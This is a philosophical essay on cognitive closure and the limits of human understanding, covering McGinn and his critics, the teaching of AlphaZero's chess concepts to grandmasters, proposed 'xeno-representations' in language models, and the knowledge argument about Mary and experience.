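In *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), McGinn extends this diagnosis to free will, the self, meaning and knowledge. He imagines beings who understand gaps between objects but cannot form the idea of a gap inside an object. They wonder how a thing can be cut in two or squashed. We know the answer, which is that objects consist of atoms with space between them. To these beings the question would look like a deep philosophical puzzle, and some might conclude that division was an illusion or a miracle. McGinn suspects that our own philosophical puzzles are like this.

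McGinn also offers a conjecture about what limits human understanding. He suggests that people understand a subject by finding its simple elements and the rules for combining them, as they do with atoms, words, or the lines and planes of geometry. Conscious states do not seem to be made out of parts of the brain in this way. McGinn does not expect to prove the hypothesis and asks only that readers take it seriously.

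The weakest step in the argument is the fourth. To explain their observations, physicists needed concepts, such as electron spin, that do not resemble anything anyone has perceived. If theorists can go that far beyond perception in physics, we need a reason to think that they could not do so with the brain. The conjecture about elements and rules has a similar problem. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, doubts that it fits economics, climate science or epidemiology. McGinn himself says that people find quantum physics so puzzling because it resists this style of explanation, yet physicists still developed quantum theory. The conjecture may therefore describe the theories that people find comfortable rather than all the theories they can construct.

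On a more modest version of McGinn's view, human minds are biased against philosophical questions rather than closed to them, so people could answer them, but with great difficulty. He compares the mind to a Swiss army knife, on which a blade made for one job will sometimes do another badly. Philosophy's slow progress over more than two thousand years is about what we would expect from either bias or closure.

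### Whether any mind with a structure has limits

Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argue for limits without saying where they lie. Vlerick sets out Fodor's reasoning in steps, which we can shorten to these:

1. The human mind has a built-in structure. (Things with no such structure, like bricks, don't have beliefs at all.)
2. A mind's built-in structure restricts the thoughts it can have.
3. So there are significant truths about the world that human beings cannot think.

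Fodor remarks that nobody would be impressed by an abstract argument that true science must be accessible to spiders. Chomsky holds that children can easily acquire only languages with a certain kind of grammar, and he supposes that a "science-forming faculty" similarly makes some theories available to people and puts others out of reach. Alien scientists with a different faculty might easily solve problems that are mysteries to us, yet be unable to solve some that we find easy.

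Vlerick accepts that the mind is restricted but denies that Fodor's conclusion follows. He imagines two creatures that think about space differently. One identifies a point by its coordinates. The other divides space into a grid, picks a square, divides that square into a smaller grid, and continues until the square is as small as it likes. Neither could think in the other's way, yet both can identify any point with the same precision. So a restriction on how a creature represents things need not restrict what it can represent.

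This refutes the inference, but the conclusion could still be true. The second creature matches the first only because it can go on dividing squares forever. If it had to stop after three divisions, it could not tell some points apart. We would need to know whether human thought resembles the creature that can divide forever or the one that has to stop, and we can't learn that just from the fact that minds have structure.

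Putnam showed that every computable learner never learns to predict some computable pattern, which seems to support Fodor. But a person who would never have discovered a pattern may grasp it at once when somebody states the rule. McGinn's closure is much more severe, because a mind closed to a theory could not grasp it even if someone stated it.

### Having a theory and finding it intuitive

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) give the most direct reply to McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, where they accuse him of using "understanding" in two senses. He wants to show that people lack representational access to the link between brain and mind, so they could never state a true theory of it. His evidence is that people lack what Vlerick and Boudry call psychological understanding, which is much the same as imaginative understanding. He describes how it feels to think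 about the problem, writing that it is "numbingly difficult" to make sense of the link and that the head spins.

A person can have either kind of understanding without the other. People once found Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, easy to grasp, but the theory was false. Vlerick and Boudry think quantum mechanics may be an example of the opposite. According to the theory, a particle can be in a superposition, which they describe as being in two places at once, and perhaps nobody will ever find this intuitive. They quote a remark attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman, that if you think you understand quantum mechanics, you don't. Yet physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to describe accurately how such particles behave. If the theory is broadly correct, physicists have representational access to something they cannot imagine, and the same might one day be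 true of consciousness.

The accusation fits McGinn's descriptions of bewilderment better than it fits his numbered argument, which is about where concepts come from rather than how anyone feels. But quantum mechanics also counts against the fourth step of that argument, because physicists again went far beyond anything they could perceive or picture.

One good answer for a defender of closure is that quantum mechanics and consciousness are different cases. Physicists have equations they can test, whereas nobody has a theory of consciousness with a comparable record of success. Quantum mechanics therefore shows only that people could have a true theory they found unintuitive. Vlerick and Boudry accept this limit on their argument and say they have not shown that the human mind is open to everything.

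The other answer is that quantum mechanics is a less clear success than it looks. Physicists agree on how to calculate with it but still disagree about what happens when nobody is measuring. Vlerick and Boudry themselves say that representational understanding requires a coherent web of accurate representations. If that web must include an account of what the equations describe, physicists may not yet have representational understanding of quantum mechanics.

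The Turkish paper *An Evaluation of McGinn's Thesis of Cognitive Closure* argues that cognitive access requires an inner grasp. Suppose a computer printed a ten-thousand-page theory of consciousness that correctly predicted from a brain scan what anyone would say about their experience, but nobody who read it could see why it worked. On Vlerick and Boudry's view, humanity might then have the true theory. If access requires an inner grasp, humanity would have only a very good instrument. The two sides could agree about everything the theory helped people predict and explain, and would disagree about whether to call that access. McGinn's claim would then be reduced to the claim that people will never find the theory satisfying, which is much less alarming than his original one.

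### Tools, metaphors and groups

McGinn compares our failure at philosophy to our inability to fly unaided. Vlerick replies that people do fly, in aeroplanes, and that judging the limits of human knowledge by the bare brain is as mistaken as judging what a crane can lift by its operator's strength. According to Vlerick, Kant argued that people could think of space and time only as absolute and independent of each other. Even if Kant was right about the unaided mind, Einstein was able to think of them differently with the help of mathematics.

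Boudry and colleagues argue that people can endlessly combine tools, metaphors and the work of groups in new ways. They therefore challenge anyone who calls something a mystery to show that no possible combination would bring us closer to solving it.

We can test this on the beings who cannot conceive of gaps inside objects. A teacher might tell them that a stone is like a heap of sand seen from a distance, since they understand heaps and the gaps between grains. McGinn could insist that, by stipulation, they still cannot think of the stone that way. But they could calculate *as if* the stone were a heap and correctly predict how far it would compress. They would have the beginnings of atomic theory without being able to believe its claims about stones. Whether they would then have solved their problem depends on whether having a theory requires an inner grasp of it, which is the same dispute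 as before.

One weakness of the challenge is that endless combinations can still leave things out. A boy who starts at zero and can only add two will never run out of new numbers, but he will never reach seven. McGinn also could not meet the challenge even if he were right, because nobody could survey every possible combination of tools, including those that nobody has invented. It is fair to ask him for more evidence than a long history of failure, but not for a demonstration. Vlerick's more modest claim, that McGinn has not established closure, is easier to defend.

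The physicist David Deutsch makes the boldest optimistic claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be explained. He holds that computers can supply whatever speed or memory a person lacks to follow an explanation. He thinks that saying other beings could understand something we could not, even with that help, amounts to saying that it has no explanation, and is no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

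The claim about speed and memory follows fairly well from computational universality, but the clerk with his pencil was universal in that sense and might still understand nothing. Deutsch needs a different kind of universality, in which people could understand any explanation and not merely write it down. The comparison with the supernatural also seems wrong. A steam engine is inexplicable to a dog, but it is not supernatural. McGinn makes this point when he says that steam engines would not become occult in a world where no creature could understand them.

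Deutsch can answer that dogs do not explain anything, and that humans crossed a threshold when they began to, much as calculating machines did when somebody built one that could run any program. The idea is attractive, and the range of things people have explained is some evidence for it. That evidence is limited, though, because it cannot include anything people are unable to explain.

### What closure would predict

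McGinn has since broadened his thesis in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, which proposes a biological law that every organism is built to know some things and not others. He lists ten kinds of closure, covering perception, attention, memory, long sentences and complicated arguments, among other things, and denies that the intellect is a "universal machine". His explanation is that mental abilities use energy, so evolution doesn't produce abilities that would merely be nice to have.

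He does not soften his position on human minds when he says that we are closed "de facto not de jure". He means that no law of logic makes closure necessary. Vlerick and Boudry define closure as a limit that holds de jure, but they use the term for a limit that follows from how our minds are built.

However, many items on his list are limits that a notebook can remove, and Boudry and colleagues would agree that bare brains have such limits. The point about cost gives us a reason to doubt that evolution produced an all-purpose mind. But people know a great deal about distant galaxies, knowledge which never helped their ancestors survive. McGinn explains such knowledge as a by-product of useful abilities, and says that where no useful ability has such a by-product, we must consider each case separately. So we can't tell from his law whether consciousness is one of the things we can't explain.

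Cognitive closure would explain our failure to solve the mind-body problem, but so would the youth of brain science or a confused question. Vlerick and Boudry suggest that asking how mind emerges from matter may be like asking how an eternal soul enters a body, where nobody has found the mechanism because there isn't one. A defender of closure needs evidence that we should expect if closure is true but not if the problem is merely hard or badly put. Such evidence might be that a different kind of mind would find the problem easy.

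### Better philosophers

Walker proposes that we try to produce such minds. Philosophers traditionally hoped for a complete account of reality, and Walker describes three responses to the suspicion that this is too much for human beings. Davidson in effect denies that there is a gap between the aim and our abilities, many pragmatists lower the aim, and Nagel keeps it and accepts that we will fall short. Walker's alternative, which he calls inflationism, is to keep the aim and improve the philosophers, by genetic engineering, selective breeding or building suitable computers. He conjectures that his large-brained primate could think about aspects of the universe that are beyond us, and accepts that his proposal would fail if such beings were impossible. He leaves open whether it would be right to create them.

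Walker suggests starting with rats, which would be easier to assess because the experimenters would understand every task they set. If the subjects were philosophers, we would be in the rats' position. Walker observes that seemingly only a creature whose understanding exceeded ours could say exactly what we were missing.

We could look for indirect signs. The new philosophers might agree on questions that have always divided us. Their agreement would be weak evidence if they all had the same design, since they might share the same mistake, and stronger if several groups with very different designs reached the same conclusion independently. They might also predict which arguments would convince us and where we would get stuck, as we can with McGinn's imaginary beings. The best sign would be a consequence of their philosophy that we could check. For example, a theory of consciousness might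 predict that an unfamiliar pattern of brain activity would produce an experience nobody had ever reported, and volunteers could then tell us whether it did.

If the new philosophers succeeded at such predictions, that would be good evidence that they knew something we didn't, but weaker evidence that we could never have known it. If they then taught us the theory, as grandmasters can learn ideas from chess programs, we must have been capable of understanding it. A century of failed attempts to teach us would be some evidence of closure, though poor teaching might also explain the failure.

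An ordinary philosopher might do better by undergoing the enhancement herself. She could remember which questions used to baffle her and report that one now seemed easy. But a brain injury might also make a hard question seem easy, so we would have more reason to believe her if she could also explain why her old attempts had failed and make predictions that she could not have made before.

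## Finding and teaching concepts that machines have and people lack

Nobody has produced Walker's better philosophers, but chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for more than twenty years. If a program wins partly because it uses concepts that people lack, we can try to teach people those concepts and see whether they learn them.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is a good subject because it learned chess only by playing against itself, without seeing human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be read from the internal state of its neural network. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looks for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed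 in 2025.

### A concept as a direction

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. The search uses the network to explore possible continuations and picks the most favourable line of play. While the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched for concepts has 16,384 activations.

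They represent a concept as a direction in this internal state, which is a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find the weights, they proceed as follows:

1. Take a position, the line that AlphaZero chose, and some lines that it explored and rated lower.
2. Record the activations at each step of every line.
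3. Look for weights that give the chosen line a higher score than the others at each step.
4. Prefer weights whose total size is small, which makes most of them zero.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 2, 3 and 4 in a rejected one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 give scores of 5 and 3, so the second activation alone distinguishes the lines. That activation might track how much space White controls. For something AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the chosen line should score lower.

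To avoid elementary ideas, Schut and colleagues started from positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of itself preferred different moves. They also assumed that a weighted sum can capture a concept, and they acknowledge that they may have missed concepts the network stores in a more complicated way.

### Two filters

Many directions found this way are useless because they represent something people already know or fit only a single position. The first filter keeps concepts that another network can learn. For each concept, the team collected further positions where the same weights favoured AlphaZero's chosen line. They took a version of AlphaZero from partway through its training that chose the same best move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained this student network to copy the finished program's preferences on some of the positions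 and tested it on the rest.

Any practice with a stronger teacher might help, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. Students learned much faster from positions that illustrated the concept. In the team's examples, a short course brought a student to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

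The second filter keeps concepts that AlphaZero's games express better than human games do. The team ran both kinds of game through the network and extracted a set of basic activation patterns from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept by adding patterns together, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns rebuilt it more accurately than an equal number of human ones, for every number they tried. There was some reason to expect a difference, since in the layer with 16,384 activations, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and grandmasters' games in 7,857.

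The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every thousand.

The second filter is only a rough test of whether people lack a concept, because their games don't show everything they know. As Schut and colleagues point out, AlphaZero learned to play the best move, whereas human players also try to exploit an opponent who is weaker, tired or short of time. So a grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely find it worth trying.

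### Teaching four world champions

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried four new puzzles for each concept. Each grandmaster therefore saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeated ones twice. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

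| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 to 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33 to 58 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25 to 42 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38 to 44 |

The counts come from the journal version and match the preprint except in the last row. The "15" in that row is probably a misprint for 16, because the journal version gives this player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits seven out of 16 but not seven out of 15 (47%). If so, the four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

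The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts tested, the same on three and worse on two. A change on any one concept is weak evidence of learning, because the players had only four puzzles before the teaching and four after. Someone who learned nothing and had a one in four chance of solving each puzzle would do better on the second four about a third of the time and worse about a third of the time. The players' eight gains and two losses are noticeably better than the four or five of each that we would expect from such a person across 13 concepts.

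Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how far chance might have moved the average, and 0.12 looks too small. Even if we spread the gains and losses as evenly as the published counts allow, it comes to about 0.32. The average gain is more than twice that, so there is still evidence of some improvement, but it is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

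The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. The students in the first filter had a control group, but the grandmasters did not. Nobody showed another group of champions AlphaZero's continuations for random positions, so the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves than usual. The authors mention this possibility but think it less likely because grandmasters routinely search for non-obvious ideas. The players also got different puzzles before and after the teaching. The team allocated the puzzles at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but there were so few that one set could easily have been harder than the other.

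An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster who found an equally good alternative got no credit. In the preprint, one grandmaster disputes a supposedly correct move. The scores therefore measure agreement with AlphaZero, not strength at chess. Agreement usually indicates strength, since AlphaZero is much the stronger player, but a direct test would have had the grandmasters play on from these positions against a strong opponent.

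### What the grandmasters may have learned

In one puzzle, for example, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance left Black's king slightly exposed. Several moves later, this allowed White to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally consider a bad trade, and still come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, White would have been losing.

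In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues say it is unclear to humans exactly what the plans in the two puzzles have in common. Roughly, they say, the concept uses small threats to improve piece placement and is connected in the network with known concepts such as space. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

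If that player learned the concept, he learned it from examples and without a definition, as people learn to recognise a composer's style. The gain would be an extension, because it required only teaching. Anyone who had taken the players' earlier failures as evidence of a limit of the human mind would have made the same mistake as the extraterrestrial anthropologists.

The study provides much less evidence about the concepts that didn't reach the grandmasters, because the grandmasters' results don't show how well people could have learned the rest. The first filter removed nearly all of the candidates. Many were presumably noise. Some may have been too familiar, since the student had to be a version of AlphaZero that had not yet mastered the concept. Others may have been real concepts that are hard to teach, and these matter most for deciding whether AlphaZero has any concepts that people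 can't learn.

The filter also used the wrong kind of student for that purpose, because the student was an earlier AlphaZero with the same architecture as its teacher. A person might fail to learn a concept that this student picked up quickly, or might learn from a good explanation a concept that the student couldn't learn from examples. The five concepts on which the grandmasters did no better could be cases of the first kind, but four puzzles and a fixed amount of study time are far too little to tell.

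### Distinctions with no human counterpart

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that large language models, the programs that learn to continue text and now run most chatbots, may represent and use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. The paper proposes looking for these distinctions, which the chess study left out, and calls them "xeno-representations", from the Greek for "foreign".

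Their proposal separates locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have located a representation when they can find it again, measure when it is active, and change the model's behaviour by strengthening or suppressing it. They have interpreted it when they can also explain in human terms what it represents. With familiar concepts, researchers can usually do both. For example, they have found a direction in some models that is connected with refusing requests. Removing it makes the model refuse much less often, and adding it makes the model refuse more.

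Researchers could know where a feature is in a model and what it does without being able to say what it means. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, a late step that alters a program's result, and a picture in which the main object turns out to be background. We might call this "overturned expectation", but the feature might not respond to many other overturned expectations, because it might track something more specific that all five cases share.

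They also point out that most methods begin with a human category, such as truthfulness or refusal, and look for it in the model. Such methods naturally find mostly human categories, so we shouldn't conclude from their results that models contain nothing else. But this isn't evidence that models do contain other concepts. Language models learn mainly from human writing, so we would expect their concepts to overlap heavily with human ones anyway.

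### The argument from counting

Pierucci and colleagues add a mathematical argument that there are more possible distinctions inside a model than people could ever describe. They treat a property as the set of internal states that have it, and a description as a finite string of symbols in English, mathematics or computer code.

Descriptions are finite strings, so we can put them all in a numbered list. Suppose that a model could be in infinitely many internal states, and number some of these 1, 2, 3 and so on. Now define a property that state 1 has if and only if the first description does not apply to it, that state 2 has if and only if the second description does not apply to it, and so on. This property differs from each described property in at least one state, so no description on the list picks it out. This proof goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor and uses the same trick as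 the program Contrary.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have only finitely many states, and one could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it. The difficulty is the length of the list, since a network with just ten 16-bit activations has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible states. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say that for real networks the gap is one of complexity.

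The argument shows that undescribed properties exist. It would show the same for the positions of a pebble on a beach, if there are infinitely many, but it wouldn't follow that the beach has concepts we lack. A property matters to a model only if it affects what the model computes, and almost none of these sets do. Pierucci and colleagues grant this, describing most of the sets as arbitrary cuts through the space of states and saying that which ones a trained model uses is an empirical question. All their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical.

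A real model consists of a finite file of numbers and a finite program, which together describe everything it computes. Any distinction it uses therefore has a finite description, even if it is billions of numbers long. The infinite version of the argument provides properties with no description at all, so no real model could use them. The interesting candidates are distinctions whose descriptions nobody can understand, and we can't determine by counting whether any exist.

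People can also understand something without being able to describe it. For example, they recognise their friends' faces but cannot describe them well enough for a stranger to recognise them.

### What an experiment would have to find

Pierucci and colleagues list three signs of a xeno-representation. Researchers can find the same structure repeatedly across a range of contexts, changing it has consistent effects on the model's behaviour, and attempts to say what it means give weak or unstable answers even though the structure itself is stable.

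The first two are demanding but ordinary. Changing any part of a network may disturb its output, so researchers would have to compare the effect of changing a feature with the effect of random changes of the same size. They would also need to test the effect on new data, because a search through thousands of features and thousands of possible effects will turn up some striking pairs by chance. A feature can also look meaningful but do little. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and others in which features matched recognisable properties of the input but had limited influence on the computation.

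The third sign needs a clear measure of failure. Suppose researchers find a feature that is active in half of a collection of passages. They could ask many people to propose explanations, then have readers use each explanation to predict whether the feature is active in passages they haven't seen. If readers were right only about 50% of the time with every explanation, while an automatic detector was right 99% of the time, nobody would yet have interpreted the feature.

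That still wouldn't be enough. The feature might combine several familiar things, such as owls, Tuesdays and tax law, and people might fail only because they were looking for a single idea. Researchers would need to check whether it splits into parts that people can name. The feature might also follow an odd rule that nobody thought of. One hypothetical example in the proposal makes distant words more likely to share a feature of their spelling. Anyone can understand such a rule once they hear it.

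### Unfamiliar or unlearnable

A feature that passed all these tests would be unfamiliar to people, but not necessarily beyond human understanding. The proposal's definition blurs the two. It refers to distinctions with no adequate counterpart "available" in human conceptual space, which could mean that people have no such concept now or that they could never form one. Pierucci and colleagues seem to want something stronger than novelty, because they exclude ideas that people would understand once they heard them. Yet they also hope that people will eventually understand some xeno-representations, which makes sense only if people can acquire new concepts for them. If it is enough that people lack the concept now, AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre might have qualified until the grandmaster learned it. The feature would be a case of cognitive closure only if people could never form the concept.

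The natural way to tell them apart is to try teaching, with the controls that the chess study lacked. Researchers could show volunteers passages, tell them each time whether the feature was active, and then test them on new passages. A second group would get the same passages with the answers shuffled. Neither group would be allowed to work through the model's calculations by hand, since the clerk with the pencil could sort every passage that way without understanding any of them. If the first group learned to sort new passages and the second didn't, the distinction would be learnable, even if nobody could put it into words. Slow but steady progress would also point to an extension.

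Failure would be harder to interpret. It would be stronger evidence that people can't learn the new distinction if the same volunteers could learn familiar distinctions of similar complexity from the same number of examples, and if networks with very different designs learned the new one easily. The evidence would be stronger still if the volunteers still failed with notebooks, years of practice and teachers who tried other methods, though nobody could try every method.

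The choice of volunteers also matters. Beginners would probably have learned nothing from AlphaZero's puzzles, and Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they suspected that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge could learn from them. Chess ratings identify those experts, but it would be hard to know whom to recruit for a distinction that nobody can name.

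## Knowledge that depends on experience or point of view

A teacher who cannot put a chess idea into words can still show a pupil positions that illustrate it, but no such lesson would give a person blind from birth the experience of seeing red. Similarly, the colour-blind woman with the spectrometer could not see the colours of her two tiles as other people do. The knowledge argument concerns whether someone in her position lacks a fact or only an experience.

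### Mary and the tomato

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson first published the argument in 1982 and restated it in *What Mary Didn't Know* (Jackson, 1986). In it, Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television, she has learned every physical fact about people and their surroundings, including everything in a completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

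1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about other people.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns something about other people that she didn't know.
3. So there are facts about people that are not physical.

The conclusion contradicts physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Qualia* counts the argument among the most discussed against that view.

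Jackson stresses that Mary learns about other people's experiences as well as her own. They had been seeing red all along, and she had not known what it was like for them. He also denies that she could have worked this out before leaving the room by making more inferences. If he is right, she could have been logically omniscient and still not have known what seeing red is like.

Jackson has since changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he holds that someone with enough information about the physical nature of our world could in principle deduce the redness of our reds. If he is right, a good enough reasoner would have learned nothing new from seeing the tomato.

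Whatever Mary gains is an extension, because her eyes and brain could always have produced the experience of red (assuming that years without colour have not damaged her sight), and she lacked only something red to look at. The case would test whether a new *sense* brings new access if she had instead been born without the cones for seeing red and only surgery could supply them.

### A new fact, a new ability or an old fact in a new form

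On Jackson's original view, the sense Mary gains from the surgery lets her learn a fact that no lecture or instrument could have taught her.

The main difficulty is that the non-physical fact Mary is supposed to learn seems to have no effect on her behaviour. Suppose she gasps when she sees the tomato. A complete physiology would presumably explain the gasp by the light, her receptors, her nerves and the muscles of her chest. If that explanation is complete, she would have gasped and said "So that's what red is like!" even if there had been no non-physical fact to learn. A defender of the new fact has to accept this, as Jackson did in 1982, or deny that physiology can explain everything people do.

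Paul Churchland objected that the argument would refute physicalism's rivals too. If Mary also watched lectures on the laws of a non-physical mind, she would still seem to learn something from seeing the tomato. Jackson replied that there is no reason to expect such lectures to cover everything about experience, whereas black-and-white lectures could cover all of physics. But if lectures about a non-physical mind would also leave Mary ignorant, the problem may be a limit on what anyone can learn from lectures.

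In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, David Lewis (1983) defends a view he credits to Laurence Nemirow. On this view, someone who tastes Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, for the first time gains abilities rather than information. For example, she can now recognise the taste and predict whether she would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) also includes the ability to remember the experience.

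Lewis compares people to a machine with two parts. One stores and reasons with whatever information it receives. The other makes a template of any pattern it encounters and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. The machine might hold a complete description of a pattern and still have no template for it, because it cannot turn descriptions into templates. When it encounters the pattern, it gains the ability to recognise it without gaining any new information about it.

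On this account, Mary's surgery would not let her answer any question she couldn't already answer from her books. She would still gain access to an ability, because by assumption no lesson or tool could have given it to her.

Jackson objects that Mary might remember a lecture on scepticism about other minds and wonder whether she has really learned anything about other people. She might worry that she is generalising from her own case alone. This seems to be a worry about whether she has learned a fact, not about her abilities, which stay the same throughout. Lewis could answer that she is unsure whether her new ability to imagine red gives her an accurate picture of anyone else. But it is hard to explain what "accurate" means here without mentioning a fact about what other people's experience is like.

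*Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* raises a different objection to Lewis, arguing that people need to know what an experience is like before they can acquire the abilities. If so, that knowledge cannot consist in the abilities, and we must ask again whether it is knowledge of a fact.

The remaining account is that Mary gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. A reader might know that Mary Ann Evans was born in 1819 and only later learn that George Eliot was. Evans wrote under the name George Eliot, so both pieces of knowledge are about the same birth. Similarly, it might be that Mary already knew all about the brain state people are in when they see red, and can now also think of it as "this experience". Philosophers call her new concept a phenomenal concept.

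A new sense would then give Mary new concepts but no access to new facts. Whether it enlarged her reach would depend on how we count questions. She could ask for the first time whether her neighbour's experience is like *this*, although in a sense she already had the answer.

The comparison with George Eliot is less helpful than it looks. The reader didn't know a further fact, that Evans had used a pen name, which explains why the reader learned something from the news about Eliot. Mary knew every physical fact, so if her discovery has a similar explanation, the missing fact was not physical. Defenders usually reply that phenomenal concepts are special and need no such connecting fact. Philosophers also dispute whether Mary lacked the concepts at all. Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill (2019), in *Notes to Qualia*, report Ball's argument that she could have them even without a community of speakers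 to learn the words from.

All three accounts have problems, but on two of them an agent with an extra sense may know no more facts than a well-informed agent without it.

### Whether greater intelligence could replace the experience

If Mary couldn't learn what red looks like by reasoning, *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974) gives a reason to doubt that a much better mind could. A bat finds its way by shrieking and listening to the echoes, which is unlike any human sense. A person can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but this gives them only an idea of what it would be like for *them* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

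A brilliant zoologist could still find out a great deal, such as which echoes a bat can tell apart, which ones it treats as similar and how its attention shifts as it closes in on a moth. Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology", which would describe the structure of experiences to beings who could never have them. He has since complained that readers misread him as saying that people can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat, and he describes later research on bats as the kind he had hoped for.

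Nagel thinks that an objective description of experience would always leave something out. In *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), he says that even a very complete theory of a cockroach's sense of taste wouldn't tell us exactly how scrambled eggs taste to it. He thinks no objective intelligence, however powerful, could remove this limit, but he also says that a being with "total imaginative power" could understand everything.

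Lewis's machine shows that greater intelligence need not bring greater imaginative power. Making its reasoning part a million times faster would not give it a single new template. But an engineer could add a third part that turned descriptions into templates. The machine could then read about an experience and put itself into a state much like having had it. It would not need to see the tomato, and perhaps would not need to meet a bat. It would have used reasoning to produce the experience, or something like a memory of it, rather than to replace it.

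Adding such a part would change a human being's architecture. It might also not be enough to let a human know what it is like to be a bat, since Nagel doubts that it even makes sense to suppose that he could have a bat's nervous system.

Nagel supports his claim that there is something to miss by imagining Martians who study people but cannot grasp what human experience is like. If they concluded that there was nothing precise to grasp, we would know they were wrong because we have those experiences. This argument is stronger than his one about the permanent nine-year-olds, in which we had to stipulate the limit. It still doesn't show that the Martians would be missing a *fact*, because Lewis could say that they were missing an ability.

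The gap may also be smaller for some minds than for others. Nagel mentions that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and that someone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine a bat's sonar. *Knowing what it's like* (2023) argues that such knowledge always comes in degrees, from approximate to exact. On this view, Lewis had some knowledge of what Vegemite was like even though he never tasted it. Tasting something similar would presumably have made that knowledge more exact. The experimental subjects who saw "olo" and called it teal may likewise have had a fair idea of it beforehand from familiar colours.

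### Deciding whether to gain a new sense

An agent who can't imagine an experience may also be unable to judge whether it would be worth having. The American philosopher L. A. Paul examines this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes what she cares about. Paul's examples of experiences that do both include having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire.

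Suppose all your friends have become vampires and tell you that it is wonderful, but that no human can understand what it is like. You can't tell whether you would enjoy the new life by imagining it. You also can't simply take their word for it, because becoming vampires may have changed what they count as wonderful.

The same problem arises for a woman who is offered an operation that would give her a sense of the earth's magnetic field. Good's argument for free evidence worked for the farmer because she knew what a well and a dry hole would each be worth to her, but this woman doesn't know what the experience would be worth to her. If 95 out of 100 earlier patients say they are glad they had the operation, she has good evidence that she would be glad afterwards. She still doesn't know whether the sense gave them something she would value now or the operation changed their values.

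Paul suggests that we can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who we will become. That gives the woman a reason to have the operation if she wants to discover this, but not if she wants to know whether the result will be good.

*Knowing What It Is Like* examines a tension behind these cases that also arises for parenthood and falling in love. People seem to need to have had an experience to know what it is like, yet knowing what it is like also seems to mean knowing the answer to a question, and one person can usually tell another an answer. If the earlier patients can tell the woman part of the answer, she knows more about what she is choosing than Paul's description suggests.

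She can also judge some of the benefits without imagining anything, for instance by checking whether the patients get lost less often in fog and how they compare with people who carry a compass. Paul's difficulty applies to the benefits that consist in the experience itself or in a change of values.

Making the change gradually doesn't remove the difficulty. Nagel says that even if he could gradually turn into a bat, nothing in his present make-up would let him imagine what the later stages would be like. The woman could stop after each small operation and ask whether to continue, but by then the operations might already have changed the standards she uses to decide.

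### Knowing everything except which one you are

An agent might know what every experience is like and still not know its own location. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, John Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker each time he went round, and he finally realised that he was the shopper.

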